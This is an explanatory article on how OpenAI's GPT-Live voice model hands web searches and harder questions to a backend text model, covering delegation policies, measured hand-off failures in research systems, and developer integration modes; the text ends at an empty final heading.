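# How GPT-Live hands web searches and hard questions to a stronger model while it keeps talking

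## What GPT-Live is and why it uses two models

GPT-Live is a family of voice models that OpenAI added to ChatGPT on 8 July 2026. The models can take in and produce speech at the same time. When a question needs a web search or long reasoning, GPT-Live hands it to a stronger text model and continues the conversation in the meantime.

Suppose a user packing for a trip asks ChatGPT whether tomorrow's trains to the coast are running. GPT-Live says it will check, and a text model starts searching the web. Meanwhile, the user asks whether a wool jumper will dry overnight, and GPT-Live answers straight away. When the search finishes, GPT-Live returns to the question about the trains. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), includes a similar recorded demonstration, in which the text model GPT-5.5 searches in the background while GPT-Live talks.

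The voice model hears the user and speaks. The backend model is a text model that does the searching or reasoning. OpenAI calls passing work to the backend model "delegation".

### Three generations of ChatGPT voice

ChatGPT's first voice mode, now known as Standard, dates from 2023, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT users complain about losing Standard voice mode*. It was a cascaded system of three models. The first turned the user's speech into text, the second, a language model, wrote a reply, and the third read the reply aloud. Each had to wait for the one before it, so replies came slowly, and OpenAI acknowledges that information could get lost between models. A transcript leaves out most of the speaker's tone and timing. Because the second model was an ordinary text model, OpenAI could replace it with a newer one, an advantage the next generation of voice mode gave up. The sample conversation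 with Standard in the launch announcement runs on GPT-5.5 Instant, a 2026 model.

Advanced Voice Mode followed in the summer of 2024, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*. A single model took in audio and produced audio, which removed two hand-offs and shortened the wait. But it was a turn-based voice model, meaning that it could not reply until the system judged from silence that the user had stopped speaking. If the user paused to think, or there was background noise, ChatGPT could mistake this for the end of a turn and interrupt. Developers of such systems can adjust how much silence counts as an ending, but a short threshold cuts people off and a long one delays every reply.

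GPT-Live is full-duplex, which means its voice model processes incoming sound continuously, even while it is speaking. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, a July 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, compares this to a telephone call and older turn-based systems to a walkie-talkie. According to OpenAI, the voice model decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It can also produce backchannels, such as "mhmm" and "yeah", which show that a listener is paying attention without taking over the conversation.

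GPT-Live still has to judge whether a silence means the speaker has finished. It can make a new guess every fraction of a second, using everything it has heard, while the older system relied on a fixed rule about silence. The Batch article goes a little too far when it argues that full-duplex "makes the guess redundant" rather than improving it. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, warns that long pauses and background noise can still set off interruptions, and that GPT-Live may answer when people in the room are talking to each other.

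Because GPT‑Live can make a sound at any time, it can also do so at the wrong time. The programmer Simon Willison, who had preview access for a few weeks, writes in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) that the model interrupted him to laugh at things he had not meant as jokes. A question about where owls hide before dusk seems to have triggered the laughter. He reported the problem to OpenAI and found that it happened less often afterwards.

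Some evidence suggests that the new design fixes the old complaint. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that OpenAI's raters preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. The language-tutoring company Speak counted almost 80% fewer interruptions than with earlier turn-based systems, according to OpenAI's announcement of the developer version, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). Both results come from OpenAI's own publicity and concern the manner of the conversation, not the quality of the answers.

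### What the split is for

A model that must act many times a second has very little time for each decision. OpenAI gives no exact rate, but at ten decisions a second, for example, each would have a tenth of a second. Reasoning models generate a long stretch of intermediate text before answering, which can take seconds or minutes. If one model had to do both jobs in a single stream, it would either stop attending to the user while it reasoned or cut its reasoning short to keep up. OpenAI says that leaving the deeper work to another model lets GPT-Live keep the conversation going while several tasks run in the background.

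This is a good reason to divide the work, but it doesn't prove that the division is necessary. OpenAI has published no comparison between GPT-Live and a single full-duplex model of similar size that does its own reasoning. Other laboratories have divided the work differently. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* cites Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, which has one part that generates text and another that generates speech. Alibaba trained the two parts as one system, whereas OpenAI runs its two models separately. The closest precedent in the article is TML-Interaction-Small from Thinking Machines Lab, which pairs a model for the live conversation with a reasoning model behind it. Full-duplex speech is older still, and the French laboratory Kyutai released its full-duplex model Moshi in 2024. OpenAI mainly added scale, since more than 150 million people a week were already using ChatGPT's voice and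 dictation features when GPT-Live launched.

The second reason is that voice had fallen behind text. Advanced Voice Mode used a single model for both speech and knowledge, so a better text model did not improve voice until OpenAI built a new audio model as well. By November 2025, people typing to ChatGPT could use GPT-5.1, while people talking to it still got a different model, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade* pointed out at the time. Willison describes the old voice mode as a GPT-4o-era model whose knowledge stopped some time in 2024. He had mostly given up using it because such an old and comparatively weak model was of little use to him for brainstorming. In Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models*, OpenAI executives acknowledge that the lack of access to the latest text models had been a limitation for users.

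Because the two models are separate, OpenAI can replace the backend model without changing the voice model, much as it could replace the middle model in the old cascade. It did so within about two months. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI let ChatGPT Voice use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for searches and harder questions, and kept GPT-Live-1 as the voice model.

GPT-Live benefits from improvements to frontier models only on the questions it hands over, although the Batch article concludes that it "inherits every frontier model improvement". The voice model answers other questions from its own knowledge, which in the developer version ends on 31 July 2025, according to OpenAI's reference page for the model, *GPT-Live 1*. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the launch, also rates both launch models below GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of intelligence. A direct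 answer therefore comes from an older and weaker model than the one in the backend, and the user may not be able to tell which model answered.

At launch, the voice models also had no broad access to tools of their own and could not run code, according to the system card's discussion of cybersecurity, so they had to delegate that kind of work to another model.

The split also separates costs for developers. OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for the voice session, plus charges for the backend model and its tools. Developers can use the same voice with different backend models. In its developer announcement, OpenAI suggests a model such as Luna for high-volume work like scheduling, and the stronger Astra for difficult customer problems.

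OpenAI argues in its developer announcement that every hand-off between models in a cascaded system adds delay and can lose context. GPT-Live also has a hand-off, between the voice model and the backend, but simple exchanges don't go through it and the user can keep talking while it happens. When a question does go to the backend, the answer still depends on what information the backend receives and how its result is returned to the conversation.

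### Versions, plans and dates

OpenAI launched two models in July. GPT-Live-1 became the default for Go, Plus and Pro subscribers, and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini became the default for free users. Speech is usually an expensive way to use an AI model, but OpenAI said running costs had fallen enough to include free users, according to Axios. Users could set how long the backend model spent thinking to Instant, Medium or High. The launch version had no live video or screen sharing, so users who wanted either had to go back to an older voice mode.

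In its 9 September update, OpenAI dropped the three voice levels after two months and gave users the same controls for model and reasoning effort as in text chat. It also moved Go subscribers down to GPT-Live-1 mini that day.

OpenAI made GPT-Live-1 generally available to developers through its programming interface (API) on 10 September. Developers can let OpenAI run the backend model (Responses delegation) or have their own application run it (client delegation). Later that month, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's voice conversations access to plugins, which connect the chatbot to other apps. It also added voice to Work, the part of ChatGPT that produces documents and carries out longer tasks. If a task in Work is still running when the user ends the call, it can continue in text.

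On 15 October OpenAI began to roll out GPT-Live-1.1 and a mini version, GPT-Live-1.1 Quip. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list more natural accents across languages, new voices for speakers of several languages, and a wider range of short phrases to tell the user that a search is under way. Only the new phrases relate to delegation, and they affect what the user hears during the wait. The notes mention no change in when the voice model hands work over or in how the answer returns. OpenAI issued a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1, which is listed in its *Deployment safety* pages.

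As of early December 2026, Free and Go users have Quip, and Plus, Pro and Business subscribers have GPT-Live-1.1. OpenAI limits ordinary voice chat in any 24-hour period to three hours for Plus subscribers and fifteen hours for subscribers to the $100 Pro plan. The $200 plan has no fixed limit.

OpenAI will retire the two older generations, Advanced and Standard, on 11 December and switch anyone who still has one selected to GPT-Live. A Japanese news report of 30 November, 日本時事新聞's *ChatGPTの旧音声2種とカスタムGPT、12月11日に終了 音声は新モデルへ自動で切り替え* (2026), still gave that date. McNeal (2026) notes in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* that live video and screen sharing will keep using Advanced until GPT-Live can handle them. OpenAI has set no date for that change.

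OpenAI defends retiring the older voice modes by saying that voice use has nearly doubled since July and that virtually all voice users are now on GPT-Live. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT's Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026) notes that the company gave neither totals nor a method. The second figure is also weak evidence of preference, since GPT-Live has been the default from the start. OpenAI had planned to withdraw Standard in September 2025 but kept it after users objected. It now accepts that the change may be hard for people used to the older modes, and says it is still working on the depth of GPT-Live's responses, among other things.

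### What OpenAI has not disclosed

*One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reported at launch that OpenAI had not disclosed the number of parameters, architectural details, training data, knowledge cutoff, delay measurements, or usage prices. The developer release later gave the cutoff and prices. The size of the models is still unknown, as is most of the architecture, except that it is full-duplex. The system card names only broad kinds of training data, such as public internet text, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. It does not explain how the voice model learned which questions to answer itself and which to pass on.

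OpenAI also has not published how long a delegated answer takes in ChatGPT. The developer announcement includes a test of turn-taking latency, the time from the end of the user's speech to the first sound of the reply. That first sound may be only an acknowledgement such as "let me check", so a system can score well on this test even if the user waits a long time for the answer.

The best description of the mechanism is in the developer documentation, which has to specify what a backend will receive and what it must send back. In a code sample from the announcement, an application passes context from the conversation to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and returns the agent's reply to GPT-Live with an identifier for that delegation. How closely ChatGPT follows this process can only be inferred. The voice models share a name and a basic design, but OpenAI chooses the instructions and connections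 in ChatGPT and has not published them. ChatGPT has also moved to GPT-Live-1.1 since the September documentation, which describes GPT-Live-1.

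## How the voice model decides to hand a question over

In the example of the trip to the coast, the user asked two questions and GPT-Live handed over only the one about the trains. The voice model makes that choice itself, just as it decides when to speak and when to keep listening. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that GPT-Live doesn't have the separate turn detector that older systems used and leaves the voice model in control.

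### A signal the user never hears

A language model generates a series of tokens, most of which are words or parts of words. Developers can also train it to produce special tokens that other software reads as signals and the user never hears. In the developer version, GPT-Live requests help by generating a token that OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* calls SpawnThinking. The service then opens a delegation and records an identifier and the time. With client delegation, the developer's application receives a notice and has to start the work. The token determines only whether and when to get help, because the notice, according to OpenAI's documentation on delegation, contains neither the user's words nor a description of the task.

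Uberti and Malkani describe a similar arrangement in ChatGPT, where delegated work runs on a separate path from the audio. They don't say what signal starts the work, but ChatGPT's voice model probably uses the same token or a similar one.

OpenAI tells developers to write "generate" and the name of the token in their instructions, rather than "delegate to the backend". It gives no reason, but presumably the voice model learned the token in training and responds more reliably to its exact name than to a paraphrase. OpenAI's own *Migrate to GPT-Live*, however, uses "Delegate to the backend when" in a worked example.

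### The delegation policy

Developers influence the decision mainly through the written instructions that they give the voice model for a session. OpenAI's template for these includes a delegation policy with three parts:

- a list, in plain language, of what the backend can do;
- when to generate the token, which is when a request needs one of those capabilities or careful reasoning, or when a correction changes work already under way;
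- when not to generate it, which is when the model can answer from the conversation or from an earlier result that is still current, or when it needs a brief clarification to understand the request.

The voice model should also generate the token before it gives any answer that depends on backend work, and it shouldn't guess the result while it waits.

GPT-Live uses the list of capabilities to decide what to hand over, but the developer sets up the backend's tools separately, so the list can stop matching them. If the list leaves out order tracking, the voice model is unlikely to hand over a question about a parcel, even if the backend could answer it. Backend settings can't fix this. For example, a developer can require the backend to use a tool whenever it runs, but that setting takes effect only after GPT-Live has handed the question over.

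OpenAI illustrates the policy with a booking assistant whose backend can check available times and create, change or cancel appointments. Suppose a caller says good morning. The policy leaves greetings to the voice model, so GPT-Live greets her back. She then asks whether anything is free on Thursday afternoon. This is a request for availability, so GPT-Live generates the token. While the backend is checking, she says that Friday would suit her better. That corrects a booking task in progress, so GPT-Live generates the token again. The backend finds two times on Friday and GPT-Live reads them out. When she asks to hear them once more, GPT-Live repeats them without using the backend. Then she says, "And can you move the other one?" The request is unclear, so GPT-Live asks what she means. She explains that she has a second appointment next week, which makes the request clear, and GPT-Live hands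 it to the backend.

If the caller says "stop" while GPT-Live is talking, she is asking it to be quiet, and the backend keeps working. If she says "cancel my booking", GPT-Live has to hand the request over, because only the backend can cancel anything.

Most conditions in this policy describe something the caller might say, such as a request to change a booking. Under one condition, though, the voice model should hand over when an answer needs "careful reasoning beyond a simple reply", a phrase OpenAI doesn't define further. To apply this condition, the model has to judge how hard the question is and whether its own answer would be good enough.

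The migration guide divides the work differently in its example of Rowan, an appointment assistant for a repair company. If the date or time zone is missing, Rowan's backend requests it and the voice model passes on the question. Every answer then goes to the backend too, even a "yes" to a proposed time. This means more hand-overs, and more waiting, than letting the voice model collect the details first. But OpenAI points out that a "yes" may confirm a time, acknowledge a question or refer to an earlier suggestion. The backend is better placed to work out which, and this approach also keeps the whole booking procedure in one place. OpenAI doesn't report a comparison of the two approaches.

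A policy can also rule out delegation entirely. OpenAI's sample instructions for a live interpreter forbid the delegation token. If a tourist asks what time the museum closes, the interpreter should translate the question for the person at the desk rather than look up the answer.

The rule about current results is hard to apply because the voice model can't detect whether Friday's free slot has since been taken. OpenAI advises developers to have their application track which result is current and send that information with the result. If an assistant keeps repeating the same lookup, developers can tell it to reuse the earlier result unless information is missing or out of date, or the user asks it to check again.

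### Errors in handing over

If the voice model fails to hand over a question that needs the backend, it may confidently give the user an outdated or invented answer, or leave them waiting for a booking that the backend was never asked to make. A needless hand-over is less harmful because the user still gets the right answer, but it adds a delay and a charge. OpenAI's guide to testing voice agents gives the example of a caller who asks what time a restaurant closes when the voice model already has the opening hours.

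Hand-overs can also come too early. OpenAI has published a timed transcript of a test call from 9 September 2026, in which a simulated caller books a restaurant table:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8.1 s | The caller finishes asking for a table on 7 August |
| 8.4 s | GPT-Live delegates |
| 9.8 s | GPT-Live begins to say that it will check |
| 11.6 s | GPT-Live begins to ask for the time, the number of guests and a name |
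| 19.1 s | The caller finishes giving these details |
| 19.6 s | GPT-Live delegates again |
| 24.2 s | GPT-Live begins to confirm the booking |

Both delegations came within half a second of the caller finishing speaking and more than a second before GPT-Live said anything. The test scenario called for only one, and the first came before GPT-Live had the details it needed to make a booking. The call still passed and scored 100% for "delegation accuracy", because that score is based on whether the assistant delegated when it had to and refrained when it must not, regardless of how often it delegated. The first delegation would have been correct under Rowan's instructions.

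An early hand-over does more damage when callers are still changing their minds. In one of OpenAI's test requests, a caller asks for a table on 7 August and corrects it to 6 August in the same sentence. A backend that acted on the first date could book the wrong evening, or both evenings if the correction triggered a second hand-over and the application didn't cancel the first.

Users will have most trouble noticing when the voice model says it is checking something but no work has started. OpenAI warns developers that a phrase such as "I'm checking that" doesn't confirm that backend work has begun. Speech and the token are separate outputs, and the voice model can produce one without the other. A search can also begin in silence, because client delegation lets a developer suppress the automatic acknowledgement.

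*Duopra* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of open voice models, gives an example of an empty promise. A user asked the voice model to search for a coffee maker, add two to the shopping cart if it cost under $50, and otherwise give an update on an existing order. The model announced its plan, but no tool ran.

### The hand-off ceiling

Some tasks can succeed only if the voice model hands them over. For these, the overall success rate is the product of two numbers:

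success rate = share handed over × success rate among those handed over

The second number can't be greater than 1, so the success rate can't exceed the share handed over, however good the backend is. Chen and colleagues call this limit the hand-off ceiling.

They measured it on Realtime-Venus-Audio, an open full-duplex model with 9 billion parameters from Ant Group and Tsinghua University, together with the software that connects it to a backend. The backend was Qwen3-8B, a small text model with access to 12 simulated services such as product search and order tracking. The spoken requests came from Full-Duplex-Bench v3, which has 100 recordings of people who hesitate and correct themselves. They ran each recording three times, for 300 sessions. To pass, the system had to make all the right calls to the services, with the right details and no extra calls.

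The voice model handed over a request in 33 of the 300 sessions, or 11.0%, and the system passed 14, or 4.7%. About 42% of the sessions with a hand-over therefore succeeded:

0.110 × 0.424 ≈ 0.047

A perfect backend would have raised the system's success rate only from 4.7% to 11.0%. If the voice model had handed over every request, and the missed requests had been no harder than the others, the backend would have kept its 42% success rate and the system would have passed about 42% of sessions.

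No service ran in 269 sessions, including two with a hand-over. The voice model spoke in 144 of them and stayed silent in 125, so around half of all callers would have heard some reply even though the system had done none of the work.

The ceiling is less of a problem in ordinary conversation, where many questions don't need the backend. If q is the share of questions that need it and h is the share of those that the voice model hands over, the success rate can't exceed 1 − q(1 − h). When a fifth of the questions need the backend and the voice model hands over 90% of them, the ceiling is 98%. At the same handover rate, the ceiling is 90% on a customer-service line where every call needs a tool.

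Developers can also have their application read the transcript as the user speaks and start a lookup without waiting for GPT-Live to delegate. OpenAI suggests this to reduce waiting, but it could also catch requests that the voice model fails to hand over.

### Training a model to act

Chen and colleagues later trained Realtime-Venus-Audio to act on requests and called the result Duopra. Unlike GPT-Live's token, Duopra's hand-over includes a written description of the task, with the user's latest corrections. Duopra can therefore fail by describing the task badly as well as by not handing it over.

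Chen and colleagues trained Duopra in three stages. First, the model learned from 12,800 example sessions, which included listening, asking for missing details, calling tools and reporting results. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it attempted each task eight times, and the training favoured what it had done in the better attempts. These two stages made Duopra's speech harder to understand, so in the third they adjusted the connection between the part that chooses the words and the part that speaks them.

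During reinforcement learning, a model that had enough information but failed to act lost 1 point for staying silent, 0.8 for talking without acting and 0.6 for asking an unnecessary question, plus 0.3 in each case for the missing call. It lost 0.3 for acting without a required detail, 0.6 for using a value that the user had since corrected and 0.2 for delegating the same request twice. It gained 0.1 for acting on a complete request within three seconds of the end of the request. Chen and colleagues thus penalized silence slightly more than talk without action. Someone waiting on the phone may find the talk worse, since silence at least suggests that something has gone wrong.

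Duopra raised the success rate from 4.7% to 44.7% with the same Qwen3-8B backend. It ran services in 86.7% of sessions and passed 51.5% of those. The gain came from the 269 sessions in which the original system had not run a service, of which Duopra passed 122. In the other 31, it did slightly worse than the original system, passing 12 against 14.

Calling services more often did little by itself to raise the success rate. Chen and colleagues also tested versions of the model that called the services directly, without a backend. Between the end of the first stage and the middle of the second, the share of sessions with a call rose from 44.7% to 56.3%, but the success rate rose only from 26.0% to 26.7%. At that point, the model still failed every request that needed two or three calls. By the end of training, it passed 47.7% of all sessions.

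That final figure is about as good as the 44.7% with a backend, given how much the results varied between runs. When Duopra could choose between calling the services itself and delegating to Qwen3-8B, it delegated in one session out of 300. It reached the factual answer after 10.4 seconds on average, compared with 14.9 seconds when it had to delegate. This voice model therefore gained little from a small backend for simple tool calls. The test doesn't cover the long searches and difficult reasoning for which GPT-Live uses a stronger model.

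When Chen and colleagues replaced the Qwen3-8B backend with a much larger DeepSeek model, the success rate among sessions in which a service ran rose from 51.5% to 64.1%. But services ran in fewer sessions, 77.0% instead of 86.7%. The overall success rate rose from 44.7% to 49.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Training also had a drawback in conversation, since Duopra no longer produced any backchannels in the tests.

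Chen and colleagues did not test GPT-Live, so none of these percentages describes it. The 11.0% is for one open model in one configuration, and other configurations gave very different results. Realtime-Venus-Audio's developers reported a 42.0% success rate on the same benchmark when they put the tool descriptions in the model's prompt and ran it offline. Another open two-part system, DuplexOmni, scored 17.0% with the same Qwen3-8B backend.

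GPT-Live was trained differently and works with other backends. For the developer launch, OpenAI tested it on hesitant, self-correcting requests with a backend model called Terra. OpenAI scored the tool calls and the spoken answers but hasn't published how often GPT-Live handed over the requests that needed the backend. The reasoning behind the ceiling still applies to GPT-Live whenever a task needs the backend and only the voice model can send it there.

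### When a hand-over isn't worth it

A voice model that handed over everything would escape the hand-off ceiling, but users would wait for the backend after every greeting, and the extra computing would cost money. *SALMONN-duo* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-model system from Tsinghua University and ByteDance that learns to weigh the benefit of a hand-over against its drawbacks.

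SALMONN-duo's voice model processes sound in blocks of 80 milliseconds, or about 12 a second. When it starts to speak, it decides whether to delegate the question, because deciding earlier might miss part of the question and deciding later would delay the answer. To delegate, the model begins its reply with a token named DELEGATE and then says a short acknowledgement. Otherwise it answers the question itself.

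Yu and colleagues also tried a separate classifier, which read the model's internal states and decided whether to hand a question over. This seems to have damaged the model's own abilities. Without help from a backend, the version with the token correctly answered 68.5% of questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA, while the best version with a classifier answered 56.9%.

To delegate well, the voice model needs to roughly predict which questions it would get wrong. Yu and colleagues had the language model inside the voice model answer each training question several times. They then chose whether the training example should show a direct reply or a hand-over based on whether those answers were correct. Afterward, they refined the decision through reinforcement learning. A correct direct answer earned 1 point, a correct answer with the backend's help earned between 0.65 and 0.9 depending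 on the run, and a wrong answer earned nothing either way.

These rewards imply a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the voice model answers correctly alone, b the chance of a correct answer after a hand-over, and r the reward for a correct answer after a hand-over. Handing over pays when

r × b > p

If r is 0.8 and b is 0.9, the voice model should hand a question over only when its own chance of being right is below 72%. If r is 0.65, the threshold falls to about 59%. The voice model then keeps a question it would get right 65% of the time, even though the backend would get it right 90% of the time. By choosing r, the developer decides how many extra wrong answers to accept in return for fewer calls to the backend.

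Yu and colleagues compared SALMONN-duo with two other full-duplex systems, MoshiRAG and NVIDIA's VoiceChat. MoshiRAG looks up nearly every factual question, while VoiceChat looks up very few. Of the three tests below, Llama Questions is the easiest, and HotpotQA requires several steps of reasoning. Each cell gives the share of correct answers, followed by the share of questions for which the system requested help.

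| Test | SALMONN-duo | MoshiRAG | VoiceChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Questions | 79.7% / 16.3% | 72.9% / 99.9% | 68.2% / 0.3% |
| TriviaQA | 80.2% / 25.0% | 75.8% / 99.9% | 38.6% / 1.2% |
| HotpotQA | 46.1% / 61.3% | 46.8% / 99.9% | 10.4% / 4.3% |

SALMONN-duo handed over more of the harder questions, and on HotpotQA it roughly matched MoshiRAG with far fewer requests for help. The three systems use different underlying models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the decision to hand over. SALMONN-duo's TriviaQA results are more informative. Handing over a quarter of the questions raised its score from 68.5% to 80.2%, but the backend model, GPT-4o, scored 93.2%. When Yu and colleagues forced SALMONN-duo to delegate every question, its final answers agreed with the backend's 98.6% of the time. Most of the remaining gap must therefore come from questions the voice model answered alone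 and got wrong.

Yu and colleagues also tested SALMONN-duo on customer-service tasks, using a modified version of the τ-Voice benchmark in which the caller never interrupts or backchannels. The backend received a perfect record of the conversation, so real calls would be harder. When SALMONN-duo delegated on every turn, it completed 65.0% of the tasks. After learning from examples alone, it delegated on 48.1% of turns and completed 57.0% of the tasks. Yu and colleagues then added rewards for completing the task and for avoiding invented facts and breaches of company policy. With these rewards, it delegated on 71.8% of turns and completed 63.0% of the tasks.

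Finally, they added a penalty for hand-overs in which the backend used no tool. Delegation fell to 62.7% of turns, and task completion stayed about the same, at 64.0%. But the measure of invented facts rose from 0.62 to 0.72, and compliance with company policy fell from 0.75 to 0.67.

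## What the stronger model receives and how it does the work

After GPT-Live hands over the question about tomorrow's trains, the backend model needs to receive both the user's question and any later change to it, such as a decision to travel on Sunday instead. OpenAI handles both in ChatGPT, but developers have to do some of this work themselves in the developer version.

### Which model does the work

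When GPT-Live launched in ChatGPT, the backend depended on the user's settings. GPT-Live-1 mini and GPT-Live-1 on Instant both used GPT-5.5 Instant. On Medium and High, GPT-Live-1 used GPT-5.5 Thinking at medium and high reasoning effort, respectively. OpenAI listed these pairings in a note to its test results and promised to keep updating the backend as it released new models.

Since 9 September, voice users have had the same model controls as in text chat, so the backend depends on what they select and what their plan allows. 0dev's *ChatGPT Voice Mode Adds Model Selection*, a short news summary, reports that Pro subscribers can use GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. In text chat, the GPT-6 option runs on GPT-6 Sol, according to a note in OpenAI's table of usage rates, so a voice user who selects GPT-6 probably gets the same model. OpenAI's developer price list now includes GPT-6.2 versions of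 Sol and Astra, but ChatGPT Voice may not use them, since OpenAI keeps some models out of ordinary chat.

Developers choose the backend separately from the voice model. The four grades of OpenAI's recent text models, from cheapest to most expensive, are Luna, Terra, Sol and Astra. In its delegation guide, OpenAI recommends starting with GPT-6 Luna and trying GPT-6 Sol for more complex tasks. Developers can also set how much reasoning the backend does. With Responses delegation, they can change the backend during a call. For example, a phone company could use Luna while a caller asks about opening hours and switch to Sol when she disputes a bill.

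### Rebuilding the request from a transcript

With client delegation, the notice that GPT-Live needs help doesn't describe the task, so the developer's application has to work it out from transcripts of both sides of the conversation. These arrive separately in short fragments with start and end times.

The notice can arrive before the transcript of the sentence that prompted it. OpenAI's migration guide tells developers to hold such a notice until they have enough text to understand the request, or to ask the caller to clarify. An application that started work immediately might act on an incomplete request.

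Even a complete sentence may not be enough. If a caller says "yes", the backend needs to know what GPT-Live had just asked her. The migration guide gives an example of what an appointment assistant might send to its backend after a caller turns down a Thursday appointment:

- the caller's latest words, "Actually, Friday instead";
- the current request, which is to find an appointment on Friday in the caller's time zone;
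- the previous result, an offer of Thursday at 2 PM;
- the state of the confirmation, which is that the caller has not confirmed any Friday slot;
- the version number of the task, now 2 because the caller has changed it once.

The application can copy the first item from the transcript. To supply the others, it must have tracked the task, including what the backend offered earlier and whether the caller accepted it.

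Transcripts can also be wrong. GPT-Live works from the caller's audio, but the backend usually gets only text. If the transcript has "August 16" instead of "August 6", the backend may check the wrong day even if the voice model interpreted the caller correctly. OpenAI's suggested instructions tell the backend to expect mistakes, unfinished phrases and later corrections, and to ask about unclear details rather than guess. This helps when an error produces nonsense, but much less when it produces another plausible date, because the text then shows no sign of a mistake. Reading the date back to the caller before booking would catch both kinds of error but add another exchange.

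Long order numbers are especially easy to get wrong, so developers can let the user type them and send the exact text to the backend. The newer voice model may also make fewer such errors. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports in *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026) that GPT-Live-1.1 handles letters and digits better than GPT-Live-1.

A transcript leaves out some information, such as whether a "yes" was hesitant or firm, so delegated questions bring back one of the drawbacks of the old cascaded system. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that makes phone calls and has to recognize a voicemail beep. GPT-Live receives the sound, but delegation doesn't automatically pass it to the backend. If the backend needs it, the developer has to send a copy of the audio to a model that can process sound.

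The developer version of GPT-Live can't accept pictures, so the application sends them directly to a backend that can interpret them. If a caller wants to discuss a photo of a broken part, for example, the backend returns a description of it in words.

### Letting OpenAI supply the context

With Responses delegation, OpenAI's service calls the backend and gives it what the migration guide calls "relevant" context from the conversation. The developer doesn't have to assemble the request but has less control over what the backend sees. The name comes from the Responses API, OpenAI's standard interface for its text models.

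The developer still has to keep a separate record of bookings and other actions. OpenAI warns that GPT-Live's conversation history can be compacted, or shortened, during a session, so a remark from early in a long call might later be missing or abbreviated. A conversation is also poor evidence of whether a booking went through.

The two modes differ mainly in who controls each step:

| | Responses delegation | Client delegation |
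|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the request | OpenAI's service | The developer's application |
| Possible backends | OpenAI models that GPT-Live supports in this mode | Any model, agent or other program |
| Where results go first | Directly to GPT-Live | To the application, which can check, edit or discard them |
| Who manages the connection to the backend | OpenAI's service | The developer's application |

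OpenAI suggests Responses delegation for developers who want OpenAI to manage the requests. Client delegation suits those who already have an agent or need to review its results before the caller hears them. It also lets one assistant use several backends. In OpenAI's travel assistant example, the application sends flight-status questions to an airline's service and itinerary changes to a separate planning agent.

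The Codex sample in OpenAI's developer announcement uses client delegation. The application starts Codex in read-only mode, so Codex can answer spoken questions about a software project but can't change the code. The application also asks Codex to reply in two short spoken sentences. A developer could give another agent permission to edit the code, but would then need to decide which changes require the user's approval.

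Developers choose the mode when they start a session and can't switch during it. The default is client delegation in OpenAI's own interface and Responses delegation in LiveKit, a framework for building voice agents. If a developer moves between them without checking this setting, the voice model could send requests for help that no backend answers.

ChatGPT probably works more like Responses delegation, since OpenAI runs both models. ChatGPT can also draw on saved memories and uploaded files, but OpenAI hasn't explained how much of that it passes to the backend with each spoken question.

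### A mode for fixed questions

OpenAI's *Accept call*, a reference page on answering phone calls with GPT-Live, documents a third mode called "decisions". In this mode, the developer gives the backend a list of questions to answer about the conversation. A "choice" question has a set of possible answers, a "score" question has a scale with labelled levels, and a "predicate" question presumably asks whether something is true.

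For example, a parcel company could use a choice question to find out whether a call is about a late, damaged or missing parcel, a predicate to check whether the caller has asked for a refund, and a score to rate how urgent the problem is. The backend evaluates all the questions together. The developer can also have such questions run when new transcript text arrives, even if GPT-Live has not delegated anything.

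This format seems best suited to sorting calls and checking conditions. It wouldn't work well for the train question, which needs a search and a free-form answer from the backend.

### Searching, calculating and using other tools

The backend model often needs tools to do the work. With Responses delegation, developers can give it several that OpenAI runs on its own computers:

- web search, which could find the latest train times;
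- file search, which looks through documents such as a company's returns policy;
- Code Interpreter, which runs programs that the backend writes, for example to calculate loan repayments;
- a hosted shell, which lets the backend run commands on a temporary computer;
- image generation.

The backend chooses which tools to use, unless the developer requires or forbids particular ones. OpenAI's service runs the tool and returns the result to the backend. The developer can block the hosted shell's internet access or limit it to certain sites. The developer's application also receives any sources, files or images the backend finds or produces, and can show them on a screen.

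Most businesses also need the backend to use their own systems. A repair company's appointment calendar isn't on OpenAI's computers, so the company writes a function for checking it and tells the backend what the function does. The migration guide's example of a caller who wants an appointment on Friday works as follows:

1. The caller asks which appointments are free, and GPT-Live delegates the request.
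2. The backend asks the application to run the function for checking availability.
3. The application runs it and sends back the result with the identifier of the backend's request.
4. The application tells the backend to continue.
5. The backend works out its answer, and GPT-Live discusses the free times with the caller.

The fourth step is easy to miss. Returning a result doesn't restart the backend. If the backend asked for several functions, the application has to return all the results before the backend can continue, so one slow function can hold up the whole answer.

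In OpenAI's sample, the calendar result shows that a slot is available and that the application has not booked it. Without the second detail, the backend might treat the slot as already booked.

Developers can also connect the backend to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving AI models access to tools. The backend may then request approval before using a service, and the application must approve or decline. In both delegation modes, OpenAI leaves permission checks and user consent to the application. An instruction in the backend's prompt can't replace these safeguards, because a model can misinterpret it or fail to follow it.

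The backend may also do the job in a way the developer didn't expect. In OpenAI's test call from 9 September, the booking succeeded although the backend made only one of the two expected function calls. OpenAI passed the call overall but scored it 50% for tool accuracy. The missing call was probably a separate availability check. Skipping it would be harmless for some businesses, but others would want to make it compulsory.

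### Several tasks at once

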